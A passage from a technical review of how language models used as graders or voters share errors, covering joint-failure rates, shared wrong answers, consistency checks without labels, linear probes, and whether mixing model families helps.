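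Shared conventions can also look like shared mistakes in scoring tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three recent language models and a classifier on seven sets of texts that people had rated on ordered scales. On every set, the four graders agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. On essays by language learners, the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was 0.38 between graders and 0.18 between graders and people. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy human ratings or a common tendency to mark low could produce this pattern, and all four graders gave lower average marks than people did on six of the seven sets. Uniformly low marking would distort a system's absolute score much more than its rank among other systems.

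### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and every model in Kohli's panel is well behind the best available at the end of 2026. Li and colleagues used a more recent panel of 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. By Kohli's formula, it was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent votes on the same three datasets. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

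The newer models also matched the human majority on MNLI no more often than Kohli's nine did, averaging 66.0% compared with 67.5%. If lack of ability were the main obstacle, models that have become so much better at other tasks would probably have improved here too. This suggests that many of the remaining disagreements with the majority come from how models read the items, or from labels that a different hundred people might have reversed.

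Other tasks give similar numbers. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 graders that scored chatbot answers, which imply ceilings of about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. These seem to be correlations between scores rather than errors. Good graders' scores ought to correlate, so the ceilings probably understate how independent the graders were. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product attributes for online shops, found an error correlation of 0.36 among 21 combinations of model and prompt, or about 2.6 votes. That panel still beat each of its members, so voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low.

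### When every model fails

Besides voting, a system can combine models by routing each question to the model that seems best suited to it, or by passing the question to a stronger model when a cheaper one has low confidence. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that all of these methods output an answer that some member gave, so they fail whenever every member is wrong. If all members are wrong on the same 5% of questions, none of these methods can be right on more than 95%.

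Chen measured this joint-failure rate on a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, though some tests used fewer. On MATH-500, all 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A system that chose a correct model whenever there was one would therefore reach the limit of 94.8%, 11.2 points above the best single model's 83.6%. On difficult programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same 5 of 63.

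The rate depended heavily on the form of the question. None of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA defeated all 52 models that answered them. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model failed 10 of 79 questions, although the same questions had produced no joint failures in multiple-choice form. With only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, if only by luck. (Five model graders marked the written answers, so this result itself depends on a panel.)

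A grader that can only accept or reject an output is like a model answering a multiple-choice question. At least one member of a large panel will usually dissent, so the limit is close to 100%, but without an answer key the evaluator can't tell when the dissenter is right. Chen's routers had much the same difficulty. On a pool of 15 models, the best of four routers captured 9% of the possible gain, which was indistinguishable from zero. One router, a language model that read each question and a summary of every member's strengths, chose the strongest member every time.

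Kohli's formula uses only the correlations between pairs of graders, which do not determine how often all the graders are wrong on the same item. Suppose three graders are each wrong on half the items, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. The formula gives three effective votes in all of the following cases.

| How the errors fall | All three wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 12.5% | 50% |
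| Always one or three graders wrong | 25% | 75% |
| Always none or two graders wrong | 0% | 25% |

The graders that never all fail together have the least accurate majority vote, because their errors come in pairs and two wrong votes are enough to win. A low rate of joint failure helps a system that can identify which grader is right, but it does not by itself make a majority vote more accurate.

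Joint failures were more common than one would predict from the pairwise figures. Chen fitted a standard statistical model, in which one common factor drives all the errors, to the correlations on MATH-500. It predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, but the actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4). That ratio is based on only 17 problems, but it grew steadily with the number of models in the pool, from 1.0 for pairs, as one would expect if nearly every model fails on a few problems for a common reason.

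### Better than the average grader, worse than the best

On MNLI, the majority vote of Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average member and as accurate as the best one. Li and colleagues' larger panel shows the same pattern.

| 32 newer graders | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grader right | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Majority right | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
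| Best single grader right | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |

Part of the explanation is that two weaker graders can outvote the best one, even when the graders' errors are independent. If three independent graders are right 90%, 70% and 70% of the time, the two weaker ones together correct the best on 4.9% of items (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7) and wrongly overrule it on 8.1% (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 86.8% of the time, which is well above the graders' average of 76.7% but below the best grader's 90%.

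Correlated errors make corrections even rarer, because the other graders tend to fail on the items the best grader gets wrong. Correlated errors must be the main reason corrections were rare in Kohli's panel, whose members had similar accuracy on MNLI and would have reached 94% together if their errors had been independent.

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) counted both kinds of reversal in every group of three models that could be drawn from pools of 20 to 30. The models were answering questions, not grading. Every group had a member that was right on a question the best member missed, but the majority beat the best member in only 10% of groups on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), 5% on TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions), and 0.6% on MuSiQue (a test that requires combining several documents). Wrong reversals were about three to four times as common as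 corrections.

Under Kim's counting rule, a panel gets credit only when at least two members are right. On a test with many options, the two weaker models may give different wrong answers, and a panel that fell back on its best member in such cases would do better than these figures suggest. Such three-way splits can't happen when there are only two possible verdicts.

Chen found a similar result for 455 groups of three models. The majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points less accurate on a mix of easier tests. Voting helped when the members were about equally good. Three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, although the gain was smaller and no longer significant when the votes were counted differently. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as graders,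 the best of ten three-member panels was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single grader was right 89.55% of the time and used a third of the computation.

These comparisons favor the single grader, because finding the best one requires correct answers, which are not available for unverifiable outputs. When Kim chose the best model on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the share of groups that beat it rose to 16%, 13% and 3%. Choosing a grader on one task and using it on another is riskier. Among the 32 models in Li and colleagues' study, Grok 4.6 agreed with the human majority least often on MNLI and most often on AlphaNLI. An evaluator who cannot tell which grader is best for the task may reasonably prefer a panel, which tends to beat a grader picked at random.

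The most accurate individual models don't always make the most accurate panel. Li and colleagues took the five or seven most accurate models on each dataset and tried replacing one or two of them. The best replacements raised the majority vote's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, often by swapping a top model for one that ranked far lower but made different mistakes. They chose the replacements and measured the gain on the same labelled items, so part of the gain may be luck. An evaluator without correct answers could not have made these choices.

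## Why models from different developers make the same mistakes

Evaluators who want a varied panel usually choose models from different companies. This does not guarantee independent errors: Kohli's nine graders came from seven model families and were still worth only about two independent votes. The remedy depends on why the errors coincide. If models fail together because they learned from the same web pages, an evaluator could look for a model that learned from other text. If the models only appear to fail because the answer key is wrong, there is no shared error to remove.

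### How often two wrong models choose the same answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures shared mistakes on three datasets. Two consist of models' multiple-choice answers from public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For the third, 20 models scored how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand.

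Two good models agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude this agreement, Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce a match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. For the résumés, they treated the human ratings as correct and correlated the models' deviations from those ratings.

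| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Items | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same wrong option, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% | – |
| Same wrong option, observed | 42.3% | 60% | – |
| Correlation of deviations | – | – | about 0.65 |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points | +0.09 |

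The last three rows come from regressions, which estimate how the figure changes with one feature of a pair while the others stay fixed. On HELM, the regression predicts that two average models from the same company match on 62% of their shared errors, while two models from different companies match on 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, developer and architecture matter more. "Same architecture" may mean more than a common design there, because the list includes models that individuals made by further training someone else's model.

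These features explain between 34% and 61% of the variation between pairs. Undisclosed links between models may explain some of the rest. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the HELM questions they both failed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

### Why more accurate models match more often

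When better models err, they may choose the same wrong answer more often because they can rule out more of the others. A weak model might choose any of three wrong options on a question, while a stronger one rules out two and, if it errs, chooses the third. Two models that rule out the same two options will give the same answer whenever both are wrong, even if they learned from entirely different sources. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth and better models may be more likely to choose them.

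Faulty answer keys have a similar effect. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of a set of four-option questions, both models answer those questions correctly, and their real errors match only by chance. Two weak models that are both marked wrong on 30% of the questions will give the same answer on 40% of those (all of the 3%, and a third of the other 27%). Two strong models that are both marked wrong on only 6% will give the same answer on 67% of those. The strong models make fewer real errors, so faulty questions account for a larger share of the questions on which both are marked wrong.

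*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports the same trend using a different measure, CAPA. CAPA uses the formula for Cohen's kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently.

The observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities each assigns to all the options. The expected agreement, c_exp, is the figure for two independent models of the same accuracy whose wrong answers are spread evenly. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of p₁ and p₂, and every question has m options, then

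c_exp = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) / (m − 1).

Two models that are right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. CAPA does not rise merely because both models are accurate, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy, and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend does not seem to arise just because strong models fail only the hard ones. Tempting wrong options and errors in the answer key remain possible explanations, since both can occur at any difficulty. Kim and colleagues drew their largest dataset from the same leaderboard,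 so the two findings are less independent than they look.

### Graders favour models that share their errors

Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. They measured each model's accuracy separately, using a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects real differences in accuracy, but with accuracy held constant, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

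A grader can favour related models without recognising them or preferring their style, because when its own answer is wrong, it will accept the same wrong answer from any model. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this effect by using one model's answers as the key for grading all the others. Each grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong. A grader from a third company therefore doesn't ensure a neutral comparison between two models, since it may share more errors with one than with the other.

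### Forecasts and Colombian law

The same pattern appears outside the leaderboards. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Dropping questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

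These correlations exaggerate how much the models have in common, because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters would have correlated errors even if their probabilities were unrelated to each other and to the events. If half the events happened and each forecaster's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.3, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.09. The correlation between their errors would be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74, which is as high as the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's errors.

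Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research. A fairer comparison would apply the same formula to people answering the same 568 questions. The résumé correlations have the same weakness, since one human rating enters both models' deviations. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

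*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Manrique and colleagues do not say how much of the 87% agreement to expect by chance, which depends on how they counted. If they counted how often pairs of failing models chose the same wrong option, chance would give 33%. If they counted the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two models guessing at random would average 67%.

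Other results show the dependence more clearly. If 15 models with these accuracies had made independent errors, all of them would have been right on about three of the 305 questions, but they were all right on 95. With independent errors and the group's average accuracy of 74.6%, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average model and beat 11 of the 15, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong.

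The models also clustered by ability more than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that shared ability matters more than shared training. However, they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, so two highly accurate models will score as similar even if they make different errors. CAPA was designed to avoid this problem.

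### Shared difficulty without shared training

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, they can have separate teams write versions of the same program, then combine the outputs by vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs for a simulated missile-defence system, which students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran each program on a million test inputs. Individually, the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

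The programs had no training data in common, although the students had read the same specification and probably had similar educations. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. This is enough to correlate failures. Let θ be the probability that a program fails on a particular input, and suppose that on any one input the programs fail independently. Across all inputs, the chance that two programs both fail is

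average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose each program fails on 10% of easy inputs and 60% of hard ones, and a fifth of inputs are hard. Each program then fails on 20% of inputs overall. If difficulty did not vary, two programs would both fail on 4% of inputs. Here they both fail on 8%, an error correlation of 0.25.

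Difficulty explains why models fail on the same questions, but not why they choose the same wrong answer. If two models guess at a hard HELM question and both get it wrong, their answers would match only a third of the time. Graders that can only accept or reject an output have just one way to be wrong, so any two that err on the same item make the same error. Difficulty alone could therefore explain much of the dependence in a panel of such graders.

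### Tempting options and faulty keys

The wording of the options is sometimes enough to draw models to a particular wrong answer on a multiple-choice test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) took nine reading-comprehension questions, removed the passages they referred to, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the answers in random order. On three of them, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. Bradley then removed the questions too, leaving only the lists of answers. GPT-4o still strongly favored certain answers, sometimes the same ones as before and sometimes different ones. This second test separates the effect of the options from any knowledge of the question, though on only nine items.

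Models can also favour an answer option because of its letter. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, models still favoured the same letters. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali removed the effect of letter preference on guesses, the remaining pattern was barely significant. This is evidence against large knowledge gaps shared by many models, but Ali's method would miss a gap that affects only one question.

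Faulty answer keys matter most when nearly all models give the same answer. Bradley examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such agreement was rare. There were 160 questions that all 37 models failed, and on many of those their wrong answers were split among several options.

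In the Colombian test, several of the ten hardest questions had problems that would affect any model. Two were about a resolution the models had not been given, one was about a ruling probably issued after their training, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two others, the correct answer was "both" or "none", and models tend to choose something more specific. An evaluator could fix some of these problems by supplying the missing documents or correcting the question, but adding another company's model would help little.

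### Where the role of shared training text is only inferred

Overlapping web text is an obvious explanation for the remaining shared errors, but it is hard to test. Spiro suggests it along with similar preference training and architecture, and does not try to separate the three. When Ding found GPT-4.1 and Claude models giving the same confident wrong answers, the possible reasons included shared biases from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), common misconceptions and faulty questions. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four developers made errors in nearly the same directions when asked about 300 writing systems, and attributes this to their training material. In all three cases, the role of shared data is an inference from matching errors, and none of the researchers measured or varied the overlap in training text.

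Spiro offers further indirect evidence. Across five topics, the biases of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the models. Spiro concludes that the models inherited these biases from human writing. Five topics are too few to establish this, and the correlation was just short of statistical significance.

There is also evidence that overlapping web text and similar designs are not enough to make all models produce the same errors on every task. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models' deviations on 62 tasks. In one group of models, the deviations had an average correlation of 0.90, but Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the group.

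*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) varied whether models shared training data. It used simple classifiers, such as logistic regressions and small neural networks, trained on tables of personal data. Each model predicted something different, such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people's records. In the other, each model learned from a separate random sample of the same dataset. The researchers counted how often every model failed on the same person and divided this by the rate expected if the failures were independent.

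Models usually failed together more often when they had learned from the same records, even though their individual error rates were almost identical either way. In some runs there was no difference, or models trained on separate samples failed together more often. The gap closed as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population contain nearly the same information. If this carries over to language models, two companies could collect entirely different web pages and still train models that make the same errors. Counting the documents they have in common would then understate how similar their training data is.

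Sharing a trained model did not always increase joint failures. In a test on photographs, Bommasani and colleagues compared classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of images and text, with classifiers trained from scratch on one set of celebrity photographs. Those trained from scratch failed together more. The researchers suspect that these classifiers picked up quirks of that dataset and that CLIP's broader training helped the others avoid them.

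For language models, the direct test would be to train the same design on different bodies of text and compare the errors. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this "costly and unrealistic" in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides half of such an experiment, with 50 training runs of small language models on the same text, using different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The runs developed in very similar ways, but attributing that similarity to the text would require a matching set of runs on different text.

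### Tuning, other models' outputs and architecture

Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and further trained separate versions of each on its own instruction data (example requests and answers) and on the other's. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared only instruction data. OLMo and T5 differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. It also measured biases rather than wrong answers to factual questions.

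Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on two public datasets. One of these, ShareGPT, consists of people's conversations with ChatGPT. So two models trained on the same ChatGPT answers were less alike than two models with the same base. The other dataset also contains answers written by models, so the comparison is a weak test of how far training on another model's outputs spreads errors.

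Such training creates a more specific problem when the model that supplied the outputs is also a grader. tianpan.co's *The LLM-as-Judge Ensemble That Agreed Because All Judges Were the Same Family* (2026) describes a 2025 paper on "preference leakage" that distinguishes three ways a grader can be related to the model that generated training data. The two can be the same model, one can be derived from the other, or they can belong to the same family. This classification concerns bias towards related models and does not establish how often two graders make the same mistake because one learned from the other.

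The evidence on preference training, in which developers reward answers that people like, is also indirect. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models were more similar to each other, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. But developers often combine instruction tuning with preference training, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Spiro's suggestion that preference training makes models confident in similar ways remains a hypothesis.

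*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) isolates the effect of architecture more cleanly, though only in small models, by comparing pairs of models trained on the same text. One model in each pair, from the Pythia family, uses attention, which gives it direct access to any earlier word. The other, from the Mamba family, keeps a running summary of the earlier text. In the largest pair, each model answered only 3 of 200 obscure factual questions correctly, and both gave a false answer to the same 182. Independent errors would also have coincided on about 182 questions, because Pythia gave 187 false answers in total and Mamba gave 195. The test was too hard to show whether architecture affects which facts a model gets wrong.

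In a second, more informative test, Sadi and colleagues hid a false statement, such as one naming Sydney as Australia's capital, among true ones and then asked the models about it. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 of 666 cases and the largest Mamba model in 566. A model's design can therefore affect whether it adopts an error from a text, which is a risk for any grader that reads false claims. However, Sadi and colleagues had used worked examples in the prompt to instruct the models to answer only from the text, so the models were partly following instructions when they repeated the falsehood. Models of both designs also repeated it most of the time, and Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis likewise suggests that adding models such as Mamba may not be enough to make a panel's errors diverse.

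Graders from different model families differ in several of these ways at once, but the benefit of combining them can still be small. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim.

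## Two models that accept the same false claim

A panel is easiest to analyse when it has two graders that can each only accept or reject a claim. Gorbett and colleagues studied this case with 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets: short factual statements, answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), answers to yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), inferences from one text to another (RTE) and statements about whether a film review is positive (IMDB). This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. The models had to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first, so they probably made more errors than they would as ordinary graders.

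### Error rates and correlation

Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when both graders accept a false claim. Its rate is the share of all false claims that both accept. If the graders accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Independent errors would overlap by chance at a rate of p₁ × p₂. The rest of the overlap comes from the graders' tendency to fail on the same claims.

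Suppose one grader accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If the better grader errs only where the other does, both accept 5%, which happens at a correlation of about 0.69. Each grader's accuracy is the same in both cases, but ten times as many false claims pass unnoticed in the second. Disagreement would expose 90% of the better grader's errors in the first case and none in the second.

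Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 in this example reduces false agreement from 2.9% to 2.2%. But if the evaluator gets the lower correlation by replacing the weaker grader with one that accepts 15% of false claims, the rate falls only to 2.8%.

### Counting contradictions instead of errors

This formula requires knowing which claims are false, but an evaluator without that knowledge can still look for contradictions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed this for systems whose answers people cannot check. For example, a chess program should give a position the same value after someone mirrors the board, but one program that plays far better than any human sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probability that an event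 would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 points on 52.6% of questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9% for GPT-4. At least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong, though nobody yet knew which.

Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to errors that two graders share. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two was true, and showed each grader the two claims separately. In one pair, the first claim put the number 61 below 72 and the second put it above. A grader that accepts both has accepted a false claim, and if the other grader also accepts both, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which both graders do this is therefore a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim, and it can be calculated without labels or working out which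 claim is true.

In the paper's example, two graders read 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the evaluator can certify 6%. In the other four, at least one grader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That grader's verdicts are consistent and look exactly like those of a grader who got the pair right.

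Further analysis of the verdicts cannot recover the missing four. If the other claim in such a pair were the true one, every verdict would stay the same, but the shared error would become a correct agreement. Gorbett and colleagues use this argument to prove that unlabelled verdicts cannot guarantee a higher minimum for shared errors than the count of shared contradictions. The only guaranteed maximum is the rate at which the graders accept a common claim, since all those claims could be false. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a similar limit for numerical scores, from which an evaluator cannot work out the error common to all graders. Estimates that go further need an added assumption, such as independent errors.

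The check therefore detects the fewest shared errors among graders that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones an evaluator would prefer to use. If two graders answer "Yes" to everything, they contradict themselves on every pair, and the check finds all their shared errors. But two careful graders with the same misconception may never contradict themselves, in which case the check finds none of the errors they share.

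Making a model more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate either. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's forecasts so that they contradicted one another less, but its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check, which requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 100%. Across the forecasters they tested, those with fewer negation errors tended to be more accurate on one set of questions (a correlation of 0.60 between negation error and forecasting error) but less accurate on another (−0.36). Checks on conditional probabilities tracked accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.92.

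A certified error may also be about a claim the evaluator invented. If a model's output is true and both graders accept it along with its opposite, their only error is accepting the opposite. The check still shows that their acceptance is weak evidence that a claim is true, but the rate of certified errors is not the rate of errors in the original outputs.

### How much false agreement there was

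Gorbett and colleagues had to separate shared mistakes from a general tendency to say "Yes". Models ordinarily accepted a claim when "Yes" had a probability above one half, and at that threshold pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false claims on average. Much of this agreement came from models that accepted nearly anything. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until each model accepted only as many claims as a classifier trained on its internal activity, and the average fell to 13.3%.

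A grader's acceptance rate can depend on details unrelated to the claims. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), worked examples that mostly showed answers being accepted raised a grader's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. With examples that mostly showed answers being rejected, the rate stayed in line with the consensus. Only one set of examples per dataset leaned towards acceptance, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models are strongly biased towards "Yes" and others towards "No".

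Matching the acceptance rates also reduced how much the check could certify:

| Share of false agreement certified without labels | Short facts | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' answers, ordinary threshold | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Models' answers, matched acceptance rate | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Classifiers trained on internal activity | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |

(TruthfulQA is missing because its answers do not come in opposed pairs.)

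An evaluator who relies on agreement mainly wants to know what share of the jointly accepted claims are false. With matched acceptance rates, this share was between 8% and 37% for the median pair of models on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB. Without labels, the check could certify lower bounds of 2% to 11% on the share. On the short facts, less than 3% of jointly accepted claims were false. Half of all the claims tested were false, because each pair of claims contained one true and one false claim. If most of the graded outputs were true, a smaller share of the jointly accepted claims would be false.

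An evaluator who has opposed claims can discard every verdict that contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues therefore recommend the check as an audit before deployment, to show how much shared error this filter would remove. The audit does not measure how much shared error would remain.

### Reading the models' internal activity

The classifiers in the table's last row are called linear probes. As a model processes a claim, it represents the text as lists of numbers called activations. A researcher records these numbers for claims already labelled true or false, then finds a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. The probe applies the same weights to a new claim and accepts it if the total is high enough. Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), the source of the short facts, found that large models' activations separate true statements from false ones in this way.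 A probe might therefore detect that a claim is false even when the model answers "Yes".

Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe takes the difference between the average activations for true claims and for false claims, while a logistic probe fits its weights by logistic regression. They expected that two models might reach the same answer through different internal processes, in which case the models' probes would share fewer errors than their answers did.

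Probes reduced false agreement because each probe was a more accurate grader than the model's own answer, so there were fewer errors to overlap. With mass-mean probes, false agreement was 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for the models' answers at the same acceptance rate. The part that independent errors would produce fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were no less correlated than the answers' errors, with a correlation of 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the answers. Logistic probes gave the same result, with an even higher correlation.

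The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without any training for the task. The gain from using probes also varied by dataset. Probes reduced false agreement from 21.0% to 10.2% on TruthfulQA but made no difference on the short facts, and mass-mean probes did slightly worse than the models' answers on BoolQ.

Probes also made the remaining errors harder to find. On BoolQ, in 73% of the mass-mean probes' false agreements, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. One reason is that the researchers trained the probes on both claims of each pair, which pushes a probe towards consistent verdicts. When they trained on only one claim per pair, the certified share on BoolQ rose from 5% to 20%.

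### What mixing model families gained

With mass-mean probes, error correlation was 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, but false agreement fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, error correlation was also lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within families.

Part of the explanation is that two of the five families contained only one model each. These models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixing families still lowered the correlation, but false agreement fell by only about one point with mass-mean probes and not at all with logistic ones. Among models of similar size, even the drop in correlation was no longer statistically significant.

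Differences between individual pairs were much larger, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. Picking the least correlated pair worked poorly. That pair had 4.9% false agreement on the short facts, compared with 0.6% for the best pair, and 12.8% on BoolQ, compared with 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker graders, whose extra errors outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

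Choosing graders from different companies also did little to reduce shared errors in Kohli's panel of larger commercial models. On MNLI, pairs from the same family had an error correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Keeping only the most accurate grader from each of the seven families reduced the panel from the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes to 1.93. Removing two graders without changing the average correlation would have left about 2.09, so the errors of the seven remaining graders were more correlated than those of the full panel.

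In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) reports a much larger benefit from combining models when each one solves the problem itself. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the most common answer among four models from different companies was right 70% of the time, compared with 43% for the most common of 32 answers from one model. The advantage remained when Liu compared panels whose members were equally accurate. Error correlation was 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families, so most of the reduction came from switching to another model, even one in the same family.

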